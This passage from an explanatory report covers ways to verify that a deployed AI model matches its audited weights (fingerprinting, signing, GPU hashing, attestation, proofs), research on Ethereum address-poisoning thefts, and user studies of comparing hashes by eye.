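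With TOPLOC, a worker records compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity as the model writes. In INTELLECT-2, workers recorded one every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A validator that Prime Intellect trusts then runs the correct model over the finished text and compares that model's activity with the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because the validator can process many tokens at once. Recording the fingerprints slows a worker by about 1 per cent.

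The fingerprints come from a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar outputs for similar inputs. SHA-256 would not work here because different graphics processors round numbers slightly differently, and even a tiny difference would change the whole hash. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, TOPLOC tolerates these differences but reliably detects altered or compressed versions of the model. But the validator needs its own copy of the weights, so an ordinary customer could not use the method to check a model whose weights are secret.

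### Model signing

A digital signature lets the user check who issued the reference hash, even if the hash arrived through an untrusted server. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how this works for models:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each file's path and full hash in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signed manifest as a separate file beside the model.
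3. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

In Red Hat's demonstration with Granite 3.2, an IBM language model, signature verification succeeds on the signed copy but fails after the user deletes one configuration file, even though the weights are unchanged. This strictness is useful for audits because a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. It also depends on the tokenizer, for example, which splits text into tokens. Red Hat notes that if publishers signed each file separately, users could mix valid files that do not belong together.

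The common format for these signatures comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used it since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Signed models have a "Signed" badge on their web pages, but the badge only shows that a signature exists. To check the files, users have to download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate and run a verification program. NVIDIA also recommends checking that the program's SHA-256 hash matches the expected value, since a tampered program could approve any files.

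One of the models with a badge is a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that they have the copy NVIDIA published, but not that Meta vouches for it. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature cannot reveal earlier changes.

Publishers must also keep their private keys safe, because anyone who steals one can sign files in the publisher's name. Google, which released the first stable version of the signing software with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, writes that the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. It recommends Sigstore, a set of signing services that removes the need for a long-lived key. The developer logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the signature to that account. The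 user's software checks that the signature came from the expected account.

Signing with Sigstore makes key management easier, but the user depends on the security of the developer's account and on the services that verify it. Sigstore partly offsets this risk by recording each signature in a public log, where developers can look for signatures that somebody else made in their name. An auditor could also use the log to see whether a developer signed other versions of a model after the audit.

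A valid signature does not show that anyone tested the model. Developers can sign any number of checkpoints, including ones no auditor has seen. The signature would be connected to an audit only if the audit record included the full hash of the manifest or the auditor also signed the manifest. Google hopes to extend signing to records such as evaluation results, which could put an auditor's findings and the hashes of the tested files in the same signed record. Google's assurance to users also depends on the assumption that the training infrastructure "is trustworthy and not compromised".

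Each new version of a model needs its own hashes and signature. Even compressing the weights to save memory changes the hash, so a company that runs a compressed copy cannot verify it against the hash of the original. An auditor would have to test and record the compressed copy as well, or explain why the results should carry over.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

Verification software usually hashes a model on the computer's main processor before the weights move to a graphics processor, which does most of the computation. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that the weights could change between the check and their use. Hashing them on the graphics processor narrows this gap. It also saves time, since hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the main processor can take several minutes.

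Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built Sentry, a system that checks weights after they reach the graphics processor's memory. Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, so it cannot use a graphics processor's ability to do thousands of calculations at once. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at the same time. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Sentry then checks the publisher's signature on the final hash.

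Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on five models, the largest of which was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters. Sentry's fastest version hashed between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor. The largest speedup came with SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions. On the same graphics card, the speedup with SHA-256 was at most about 30-fold, because modern main processors have special instructions for SHA-256. Sentry needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL's 8.6 gigabytes of weights, and creating a signature took about 9 milliseconds. Four different graphics processors produced identical hashes.

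These results suggest that it would be practical for a company to check a model every time it is loaded. However, GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards, and the tests did not cover models spread across many graphics processors.

The final hash of a Merkle tree differs from the file's SHA-256 hash, even when the tree uses SHA-256 at every step. Comparing the two would give a false alarm, as comparing Stable Diffusion's old and new identifiers did. Sentry can also record a separate hash for each layer of a model, so an auditor could see which layers had changed after further training.

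Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose a similar system for the company's graphics processors. They write that it cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model "from minutes to seconds". This claim about the design has less evidence than Gan and Ghodsi's timings for individual models, but it is plausible. At the transfer rate Spoczynski and Melara give, 32 gigabytes a second, copying the model to the graphics processor would take about three seconds.

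Their design would also have the hardware sign a statement of the result so that someone elsewhere could rely on it, but they list this as a future feature that depends on Intel's TDX Connect. Without that signature, hashing on the graphics processor helps a company that controls its own servers, but a hosted customer must still trust the provider. Sentry has the same limit, because Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the check is honest.

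### Attestation and recomputation for hosted models

Attestation can give a customer using a hosted model evidence from the hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The processor measures the software in this area and signs the result. The customer can then check the signature and confirm that the expected program is running, even if the provider controls everything else on the machine.

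Running the whole model in the protected area would be simplest, but Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider this impractical for large models, which need too much memory and usually run across several processors. When they trained a small image model entirely in a protected area, the run took 211 seconds instead of the usual 7.

Their system, AFTUNE, runs the model on ordinary hardware and uses the protected area only to check samples of the work. It covers both fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and answering requests. For a request, it works as follows:

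1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights in advance.
2. While the model answers, the provider saves the numbers that pass between groups of layers, called blocks, and sends the customer their hashes.
3. The customer later chooses one or more blocks to check.
4. An attested program in the protected area loads the weights and saved numbers for those blocks and checks them against the hashes. It repeats the calculation and reports to the customer whether the results agree.

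The weights never leave the provider's machines. The provider computes the hashes, but it has to send them before it knows which blocks the customer will choose. It cannot change its records afterwards without changing their hashes, and it does not control the program that repeats the calculation.

To connect this with an audit, the auditor would independently compute the published hash from the weights it tested. A customer's check would then show that the audited weights had produced the answer. The auditor would have to use AFTUNE's hashing method, because AFTUNE hashes pieces of the weights in parallel and then hashes the list of results.

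Checking only a sample can miss a problem. In Jin and colleagues' example, 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrong and the customer checks ten at random. Each block checked has about a 90 per cent chance of being correct, so all ten will be correct about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). The customer finds the problem the other 65 per cent of the time.

If the provider replaces the entire model, every block is wrong, so checking one block of a request is enough to reveal the change. If it does this for one request in ten, a customer who checks 22 requests at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Jin and colleagues calculate that, for a fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter model, checking half the blocks would have a 50 to 75 per cent chance of detecting a change to 10 per cent of the parameters. A customer who needs certainty can check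 every block, but this takes more work.

The repeated calculation may differ slightly from the original because processors round numbers differently, so the program has to allow a small margin. When Jin and colleagues tested answers to requests, the rounding differences with 16-bit numbers were too large for a reliable check. The check worked well with 32-bit numbers, but these take up twice as much memory.

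Zero-knowledge proofs are another approach, and they don't need trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data involved. A provider could use one to show that particular weights produced an answer while keeping the weights secret. However, these proofs are slow to compute. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model, and Anchuri and colleagues put the usual time for billion-parameter models at hundreds of seconds per query.

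*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to reward models, which score other models' answers. A reward model produces one score instead of a long text, so there is less to prove. Each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to create and 2 to 5 seconds to check. *VRMaaS* suggests using the proofs for audits and payments that can wait.

Liao and colleagues also found that a proof of the calculation was not enough by itself. In an experiment with two small models, they changed details of the surrounding service in six ways, and an ordinary proof stayed valid each time. Their own system rejected all six changes because it ties each proof to a particular request, set of weights and configuration. Its proofs still do not show that the reward model is well trained or unbiased, and they do not cover the step that turns the original text into numbers.

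The table compares the costs of the three methods that repeat or prove a model's calculations.

| Method | What the person checking must trust | Model size, in parameters | Extra work for whoever runs the model | Work to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | A validator with a copy of the weights | 32 billion | About 1 per cent lower speed | Up to 100 times faster than writing the answer |
| AFTUNE (fine-tuning) | The maker of the trusted hardware | 14 billion | 11 to 28 per cent more training time | 30 to 122 seconds per block |
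| VRMaaS | The cryptography behind the proof | 1 to 8 billion | 50 to 206 seconds per score | 2 to 5 seconds per score |

AFTUNE also needs a lot of storage. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the provider had to save between 179 and 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. Larger blocks reduced the storage and the extra training time but made each block slower to check.

Attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip maker. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in the protected area would undermine AFTUNE's guarantees. Trusting the chip maker may still be better, because it has less to gain than the provider from secretly replacing one customer's model. But attestation would be a weak safeguard for a customer who distrusts the chip maker, or for a government that distrusts the chip maker's home country.

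The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has presented CommitLLM, a scheme for models with public weights in which the provider also commits to its work first and submits to checks later. The group describes it as a compromise between zero-knowledge proofs, which it considers too computationally demanding for everyday use, and methods that try to recognise a model from statistical patterns in its answers, which it says can be fooled.

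### What evaluators can verify about the deployed model

Outside evaluators often test the most advanced models through a hosted service, as customers use them. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a programming interface. OpenAI gave it access to "the final checkpoint" and to another version it called "railfree". OpenAI also provided the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up the company's coding tool, and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received does not include a hash or a copy of the weights.

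METR could report what it found in the model that OpenAI served, but it had to rely on OpenAI to say which checkpoint that was. The name GPT-5.6 Sol does not identify the checkpoint, because it covered at least two versions during the test. A customer who wanted to confirm that OpenAI later deployed the tested version would have no hash to compare against.

New agreements give some evaluators inside access to AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. If that access extended to the servers, an evaluator could hash the weights itself, during a test and again on the machines that serve customers, instead of relying on a hash supplied by the company.

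In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The headings in its protocols section cover the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none mentions hashes or checkpoints. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

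The pilots are also short. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six. Even if these evaluators could hash the deployed weights, they could not check models that OpenAI deployed after they left. A continuing check would need software that compares the full hash each time a server loads the model, and either attestation or regular outside inspection of that software.

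Apollo Research has also argued that matching the deployed model to the tested one is not enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. Evaluators who work throughout training will see many checkpoints, so they would need to record a full hash with each result to show which checkpoint it came from.

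Companies may worry about disclosing confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluator found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other AI developers. That reason would hardly apply to a hash, which reveals nothing useful about the weights, although a series of published hashes would show how often a company changed its model. Jin and colleagues already assume in their system that providers of secret models will publish a hash.

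Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. So Apollo could say whether it was able to confirm that the models it tested were the ones OpenAI deployed.

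## What lookalike blockchain addresses show about cost and victims

Cook's commit and the copied OpenPGP keys showed that people can produce short matches on purpose, but neither case shows how many people were fooled. Since late 2022, thieves have made Ethereum addresses that begin and end like somebody else's and tricked people into sending money to them. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of payments that many computers maintain together, so researchers can count both the attempts and the thefts.

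### How address poisoning works

An Ethereum address works like an account number. Its 40 hexadecimal characters encode the last 160 bits of a hash of the owner's public key. Hardly anyone can remember one, so wallets (programs for holding and sending cryptocurrency) and explorers (websites for looking up transactions) usually display only the beginning and end. In January 2025, Tsuchiya and colleagues found that the wallets MetaMask and Phantom displayed the first four and last four characters, while Trust Wallet displayed the first two and last four. Guan and Li reported in *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (2024) that Etherscan, the most popular explorer, displayed the first eight and last nine.

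People who pay the same recipient again often copy the address from their transaction history. In address poisoning, a thief adds a lookalike address to that history soon after a genuine payment, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong one. Some thieves send the victim a tiny sum from the lookalike address. Others record a zero-value transfer from the victim to the lookalike, which popular tokens allow without the victim's permission, so the victim seems to have paid that address. Thieves also create counterfeit tokens so they can add an entry showing the same amount as the genuine payment.

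A theft in May 2024 shows how little of an address has to match to fool someone. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim who sent 0.05 ether, Ethereum's own currency, to the right address, possibly as a test. That payment gave the thief an opening, and within minutes the victim's transaction history also contained a lookalike address with the same first four and last six characters. About an hour later, the victim sent the lookalike 1,155 wrapped bitcoin (a token that tracks the price of bitcoin), worth about $70 million. Nobody can reverse a blockchain payment, but the thief later returned the money, according to a news report that Tsuchiya and colleagues cite.

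### Counting attempts and thefts

Tsuchiya and colleagues searched two blockchains for attacks between 1 July 2022 and 30 June 2024. One was Ethereum. The other was Binance Smart Chain (BSC), which has the same address format but much lower fees. They started from payments in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar, and their software worked as follows:

1. It recorded the sender and recipient of each stablecoin payment.
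2. It examined other transfers involving the sender over the next 20 minutes.
3. It flagged any address that matched the recipient's in at least the first three and last four characters.
4. It classed a transfer involving that address as poisoning if the amount was zero or under $10, or if the token was counterfeit.
5. It counted a theft only if the sender later paid genuine tokens to the lookalike.

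About one in 268 million pairs of random addresses matches in those seven positions. Someone who dealt with 19,290 addresses would still have an even chance of meeting such a pair by accident, so the researchers excluded a few extremely active accounts. They then tested the software on addresses that Guan and Li had labelled. It found 97.2 per cent of the lookalikes and flagged no harmless addresses. Two of the researchers also checked the 30 largest thefts on each blockchain by hand and confirmed them all.

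| | Ethereum | BSC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning transfers | 17.4 million | 252.7 million | 270 million |
| Addresses targeted | 1.3 million | 16.1 million | 17 million |
| Thefts | 1,738 | 4,895 | 6,633 |
| Amount stolen | $79.3 million | $4.5 million | $83.8 million |
| Median theft | $2,160 | $85 | – |
| Poisoning transfers per theft | 10,000 | 52,000 | 41,000 |

The paper calls all 17 million targeted addresses victims, but only about 5,500 of them lost money. The university's announcement of the study, from Carnegie Mellon's security institute CyLab (2026), gives the success rate as roughly one in 10,000, which is the rate for Ethereum. The rate for the two blockchains together is about one in 41,000.

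The error rate among people who had to choose between two addresses could be much higher than either figure. Many targets may never have paid the same recipient again, or may have used a saved address, and some wallets hide poisoning transfers. The ledger records who sent money where, but not what the sender looked at first, so it can't show how many targets faced that choice.

A few large thefts account for most of the losses. The largest, of $20 million, makes up a quarter of the Ethereum total, although the stablecoin's issuer froze the thief's address within an hour. The $83.8 million is a minimum because it includes only stablecoins. It leaves out the $70 million theft of May 2024, for example, because that payment was in wrapped bitcoin, although the software did detect the poisoning attempt behind it.

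Guan and Li built a separate detection system and used it on Ethereum alone, for November 2022 to February 2024. They found more than 14 million poisoning transfers aimed at 1.44 million addresses. About 0.1 per cent of these addresses (1,858) together lost between $82 million and $90 million, depending on the price of ether. The total could be as high as $144 million if it includes payments from addresses that no thief had targeted, which Guan and Li considered possible thefts because one person may own several addresses.

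For the same months, the two systems measured $76.81 million and $76.79 million in stablecoin thefts. Because the systems were built separately, their close agreement makes the loss figures unusually reliable. Estimates of the thieves' expenses differed more. Guan and Li estimated $25.5 million in transaction fees using a fixed price for ether, while Tsuchiya and colleagues got $14.9 million using the price on the day of each attack. The second method is better, since ether was much cheaper than the fixed price for most of that period. Tsuchiya and colleagues also report 13 times as many attempts as earlier studies, but nearly all of the difference comes from adding BSC.

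### Attacks since mid-2024

The thefts have continued. Dau and colleagues counted 4,209 payments to lookalike addresses on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025, with losses of about $166 million. That loss is twice the earlier total, partly because they included ether and 100 kinds of token. Without the $70 million theft, the total is about $96 million. They estimate that $38 million of the proceeds went into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from.

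On 19 December 2025, one victim lost $50 million in a single payment, according to CyLab. That is equal to 60 per cent of the total losses Tsuchiya and colleagues had counted over two years on two blockchains.

Attempts seem to have become much more common after 3 December 2025, when an upgrade called Fusaka made Ethereum cheaper to use. The blockchain researcher Andrey Sergeenkov found that fees fell sixfold and attacks surged, according to The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum*. *Address Poisoning Attacks Surge on Ethereum Following Fee Reduction* (Bashir, 2026) cites Etherscan figures showing that transfers of less than one cent in the stablecoin USDT rose from 4.2 million to 29.9 million. FXStreet's *Etherscan warns of surge in address poisoning scams on Ethereum* (2026) gives the same increase as 612 per cent and mentions similar rises for two other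 stablecoins.

Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post-Fusaka Activity Surge* estimates that tiny stablecoin transfers now make up about 11 per cent of Ethereum transactions and involve 26 per cent of active addresses on an average day. Some are probably harmless, since people also send small sums for ordinary reasons. The figures count transfers rather than thefts, so they do not show that losses rose as much.

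Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, looked for transactions whose only effect on the ledger was to pay a fee. Address poisoning accounted for 53 per cent of those that went through on Ethereum between September 2023 and July 2025, before the upgrade. The true share is probably higher, because their list of known attacks had a gap of several months. Transactions of this kind were only about 1 per cent of all Ethereum activity.

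### What the matches cost

Thieves find lookalike addresses by trial and error, the same way Cook found a matching commit. To estimate the cost, Tsuchiya and colleagues linked attacks that shared an address or a transaction into 49 groups, seven of them much larger than the rest. They measured how fast ordinary processors and a graphics processor could generate addresses, calculated the expected work to find a group's closest match, and multiplied it by the price of renting similar machines.

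Most large groups matched no more than 14 characters, counting both ends of the address. An ordinary processor would need 1.81 days to match 14, at a cost of about $43. Group 1, which made the most lookalikes, matched up to 20. That would have taken more than 41,000 machines with ordinary processors running for the full two years, so the researchers think the group used graphics processors. They estimate that its computing cost at most $1.7 million.

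Both estimates assume that the thief can use a match with any of about a million target addresses. By the 16^n/r rule, imitating one particular address would take about a million times as much work.

| Matching characters | Expected trials, any of a million targets | Estimated cost with a million targets | Expected trials, one chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7.2 × 10^10 | $43 | 7.2 × 10^16 |
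| 20 | 1.2 × 10^18 | At most $1.7 million | 1.2 × 10^24 |

A million is close to 16^5, so the same work matches about five fewer characters when the target is one chosen address instead of any of a million. A 14-character match corresponds to a nine-character match, and Group 1's 20 characters correspond to 15.

The assumption of a million targets fits the three largest groups, which imitated between 833,000 and 1.09 million different addresses. Group 4 imitated only 308,000. With that many targets, the estimate for 14 characters rises from $43 to about $140.

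The researchers did not include the time needed to check each new address against the list of targets, so their estimates are too low. But they used rental prices, and a group with its own machines would probably pay less. The $43 figure is for ordinary processors. At the study's prices, a graphics processor would do the same work for roughly 1/400 of that amount.

The formula also uses a fixed split of matching characters between the start and end of the address, although the researchers assume that thieves will accept any split with at least three characters at the start and four at the end. Fourteen characters can be split in eight such ways, and accepting all of them makes a match about 7.6 times as likely. The dollar figures are therefore rough, but these corrections are all far smaller than the factor of a million for the number of targets.

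Nicolas Christin, a co-author of the study, compared the attacks to "buying lottery tickets that cost pennies". Most groups spent very little on computing compared with transaction fees. Group 2 spent $2.7 million, nearly all of it on fees, and stole $29 million. According to CyLab, some groups earned 10 to 20 times what they spent.

### What predicted success

Tsuchiya and colleagues found no strong linear relation between similarity and success across all the lookalikes, although they had expected closer matches to fool more people. Some very close matches did do well, such as those with seven matching characters at the start and ten at the end.

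Similarity mattered more when thieves competed. In 79 per cent of the successful attacks on Ethereum, thieves had targeted the victim with more than one lookalike address. The researchers ranked the lookalikes in each case and found that victims disproportionately chose the most similar one or the one that had appeared first. This is a fairer test of similarity because it compares addresses used against the same person. It does not show that the victim would have avoided the mistake if the weaker imitations had been the only ones.

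The results for the four largest groups also suggest that matching extra characters brought little benefit. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's figures for addresses, thefts, revenue and costs.

| Group | Closest match | Lookalike addresses | Thefts | Lookalikes per theft | Revenue per dollar spent, excluding computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 characters | 1.39 million | 440 | 3,200 | $1.49 |
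| 2 | 14 characters | 1.22 million | 363 | 3,400 | $10.74 |
| 3 | 14 characters | 1.20 million | 277 | 4,300 | $3.70 |
| 4 | 14 characters | 0.47 million | 109 | 4,300 | $2.35 |

Group 1 had far more computing power than Group 2 but needed almost as many lookalikes per theft. When the seven largest groups competed for the same victims, each won about half the time. The researchers conclude that making more lookalikes of slightly lower quality might have been more profitable.

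One likely reason is that victims cannot see differences in characters their wallet does not display. If a wallet displays four characters at each end, a lookalike that matches those eight looks the same as one that matches 20. The study included only lookalikes with at least seven matching characters, so it does not measure how well shorter matches work.

Guan and Li found some evidence that thieves adapt to what people can see. They scored similarity by counting characters that were identical or looked alike, such as 8 and B. Most lookalikes scored between 7 and 10, but a second cluster, between 13 and 16, began to appear after March 2023. Etherscan had recently started displaying 17 characters instead of 14, and Guan and Li suspect that thieves responded by making closer matches. The arrival of a single group could also explain the change, because Tsuchiya and colleagues found a similar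 second cluster only in Group 1, which became active around February 2023.

Thieves also benefited from acting quickly. Guan and Li found that 47 per cent of poisoning transfers followed the genuine payment within about two minutes. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* describes one payment that attracted 13 poisoning transfers within a couple of minutes.

Thieves also concentrated on people who held more money, made more payments or sent larger sums. Among the targeted addresses, the number of attacks received had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the number of payments made and 0.45 with the size of the largest payment, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But thieves also wasted a lot of effort. They made 143,764 lookalikes of one Coinbase address that ordinary users do not normally pay directly, and the researchers found no successful theft that involved it.

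### Defences

Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that wallets and explorers show more of each address, hide suspected poisoning transfers and ask for confirmation before sending money to a lookalike. Some were already filtering transfers by January 2025. When the researchers poisoned their own account, Trust Wallet and Phantom hid the zero-value and counterfeit transfers but showed the tiny one. Most of the explorers they tested also missed tiny transfers, although Etherscan caught all three kinds by mid-January. Tiny transfers made up only 1.5 per cent of the attempts in the two-year study, but they are the kind that multiplied after Fusaka. Lower fees made them cheaper to send, and the filters may have given thieves another reason to use them.

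Filtering also carries a risk for wallet companies. Christin told CyLab that a filter needs to be "nearly perfect", because users get angry if it hides a legitimate payment. Some people send zero or a tiny amount to test an address, and these transfers can look just like poisoning.

Displaying more characters of an address forces thieves to match more of them only if users read the extra ones. Guan and Li discuss displaying a randomly chosen part of the address instead. A thief could not know in advance which characters to match, but users would have trouble recognising even their own addresses.

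Changes to the blockchain itself could make lookalike addresses harder to generate. One is to make each address slower to compute, which would hardly affect an ordinary user who needs only a few but would slow down a thief who generates billions. Another is to write addresses using a larger set of symbols. Tsuchiya and colleagues give the example of Bitcoin's 58-symbol alphabet, which would make a seven-character match about 8,000 times harder than it is with 16 symbols.

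The attack also happens on Bitcoin, although Bitcoin should be a less attractive target because most of its users do not reuse addresses and so have less reason to copy one from their history. In *Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks*, Lopp searched for simple payments in which the sending and receiving addresses had the same first four and last four characters, and found just under 48,000 over 18 months.

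Tsuchiya and colleagues also consider replacing addresses with readable names, as the web does with domain names. But thieves could then register misspelled names or take over expired ones. Stablecoin contracts could refuse zero-value transfers that the sender has not approved, but developers rejected this change because it would break existing programs.

The researchers recommend that individual users keep a list of trusted addresses. Users have to check all 40 characters when they add an address, but can then select the saved entry for each payment instead of copying from a history that anyone can add to.

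## How many characters people actually compare

Comparing two full SHA-256 hashes by eye means checking 64 characters. Researchers have tested how well people do this with near-matches, pairs of strings that agree in some places and differ in others. Participants missed between 0 and 72 per cent of near-matches, depending on the format and length of the strings.

Most of the experiments used fingerprints, the shortened hashes people use to check encryption keys. The study by Meylan and colleagues is the closest to checking a model, because its participants compared the SHA-256 hashes of downloaded files.

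### An eye-tracking study of 40 students

Meylan and colleagues chose 40 students from 120 volunteers at two universities in Lausanne, Switzerland. In a laboratory, each student downloaded four programs, ran a command to compute each file's hash and compared the result with the hash on the download page. The two hashes appeared side by side on one screen, and an eye tracker recorded the student's gaze 60 times a second. The instructions explicitly asked for the comparison, but they also asked for details such as the program's version number, to make it less obvious that the study was about hashes.

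The download page for the third program, Transmission, showed a false hash. The researchers had kept the first ten and last ten characters of the real hash and changed the 44 in between, to imitate a forged file whose hash matches the original's in 20 characters, or 80 bits. Fifteen students (38 per cent) did not notice. The sample was small, so the true rate for similar students could be from about 24 to 53 per cent.

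Students looked less at each successive quarter of the computed hash. On average, their eyes paused 25 times on the first quarter, 22 on the second, 14 on the third and 11 on the last. These figures probably exaggerate the decline because they cover all four programs, including the one with the false hash. That hash began to differ at the eleventh character, and students who noticed the difference went back and forth over the first half instead of reading on.

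The results for the three genuine hashes show people's habits more clearly. The table adds up the study's figures for how often students looked directly from a quarter of one hash to the same quarter of the other, in either direction.

| Quarter of the hash | Students who caught the false hash | Students who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.4 looks per hash | 1.3 |
| Second | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Third | 3.3 | 0.1 |
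| Last | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Students who missed the false hash usually compared the beginning, sometimes the end and rarely the middle. They cannot have compared the whole first quarter, because its last six characters were wrong. The researchers suggest these students may have assumed that the rest matched if the beginning did.

On the genuine hashes, students who caught the false one spent an average of 15.6 seconds looking at the characters, compared with 4.0 seconds for those who missed it. The students who caught it typically looked back and forth between the two hashes about ten times, since 64 random characters are hard to hold in memory. The difference between the groups was consistent across all four programs, so it seems to reflect a general habit rather than a lapse on one hash.

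Meylan and colleagues also remark that the last ten characters probably mattered little, and that a file matching only the first ten might have fooled people just as well. They did not test this, and their data give some reason to doubt it, because the students who missed the false hash looked at the end more often than the middle and some might have noticed a difference there. If the remark is right, a careless reader of a 64-character hash gets only 40 bits of protection, the same as from a ten-character prefix.

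Knowing what a hash is for did not seem to help. Twelve of the 40 students already knew about checksums (hashes published for checking downloads), and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the other students in how often they caught the false one. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers suggest that informed users may understand the check better but do it more carelessly, because they know that an accidental change would almost certainly alter the first few characters. That is true of accidental changes, but a forger can exploit users who check only those characters.

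The students' average age was 22.5, and the laboratory was an artificial setting. The researchers expect people to miss more at home, where nobody has asked them to compare anything and they are eager to run the program.

### When software makes the comparison

In the second half of the experiment, the same students switched on the browser extension that Meylan and colleagues had built. The extension looks for strings on the page that look like hashes, computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with those strings. This took about ten seconds for a one-gigabyte file on a 2014 laptop.

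The students downloaded one program with a correct hash and then another, Audacity, with a false one. The extension showed a warning about Audacity, but only 40 per cent of the students stopped. More of them had caught a false hash by eye in the first half of the study.

The two results are not directly comparable. The extension always came second, and its warning always followed a message that a file was fine, so students may have stopped paying attention to the messages. The most common reason students gave for continuing was that they ignored pop-ups on web pages because there were too many and they were often irrelevant or even scams. One student said they would have downloaded the file at home anyway, because the antivirus had not flagged it and the website seemed trustworthy. In the exit questionnaire, 26 of the 40 could not explain what the check was for.

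The researchers then revised the extension and tested it for four months on the computers of 134 students. The new version deleted a file with the wrong hash, and the user had to click "Download again (dangerous)" to get it back. A control group had a version that collected data but gave no warnings.

At the end, the researchers asked everyone to install two programs, one of which had a false hash. Of the 48 students who received warnings and completed this task, 12 (25 per cent) did not install the program with the false hash. In the control group, 4 of 69 did not install it, because they had misunderstood the instructions. Most of those who overrode the warning said they trusted the university, so the result may understate how often people would heed a warning about a stranger's file.

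The four months also showed how rarely ordinary users deal with hashes. The students visited about 658,000 web pages, and the extension flagged 153 as containing hashes, 43 of them wrongly. When it asked whether they had noticed the hash on the page, only 4 of the 35 who answered said yes. The extension checked 17 downloads in ordinary use, and all matched their hashes.

Automatic comparison solves only part of the problem if a person can dismiss the result. A program that loads models could prevent that by refusing to run a file with the wrong hash, much as the workers in INTELLECT-2 discard a checkpoint that fails the check.

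### Words, digits and sentences

Some researchers have tried to make hashes easier to compare by writing them differently. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016), 1,047 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared fingerprints in six formats. Each fingerprint had 112 bits, which is 28 characters in hexadecimal.

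Participants saw a picture of a business card beside a phone, each showing a fingerprint, and clicked to say whether the fingerprints matched. After four practice rounds, each person made 40 comparisons that counted, including four near-matches. Two more pairs were obviously different, and the researchers excluded the 46 people who got these wrong. The near-matches agreed in 80 of the 112 bits, including the first 24 and the last 24. In hexadecimal, 20 characters were the same and eight in the middle were different.

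| Format | Near-matches missed | Average time | Identical pairs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 10.4% | 11.2 seconds | 0.5% |
| PGP word list | 8.8% | 13.0 seconds | 0.5% |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 8.5% | 10.2 seconds | 2.6% |
| Decimal digits | 6.3% | 10.6 seconds | 0.3% |
| Peerio word list | 5.7% | 8.7 seconds | 0.4% |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 seconds | 1.5% |

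Hexadecimal, the usual format for model hashes, had the highest miss rate. The difference was statistically significant when compared with digits, the Peerio words and sentences, but the differences from Base32 and the PGP words could be due to chance. Participants caught near-matches most often with the sentences and liked them best. The sentences are grammatical but meaningless, such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer." Longer ones caused some false alarms when they wrapped onto a new line on the phone.

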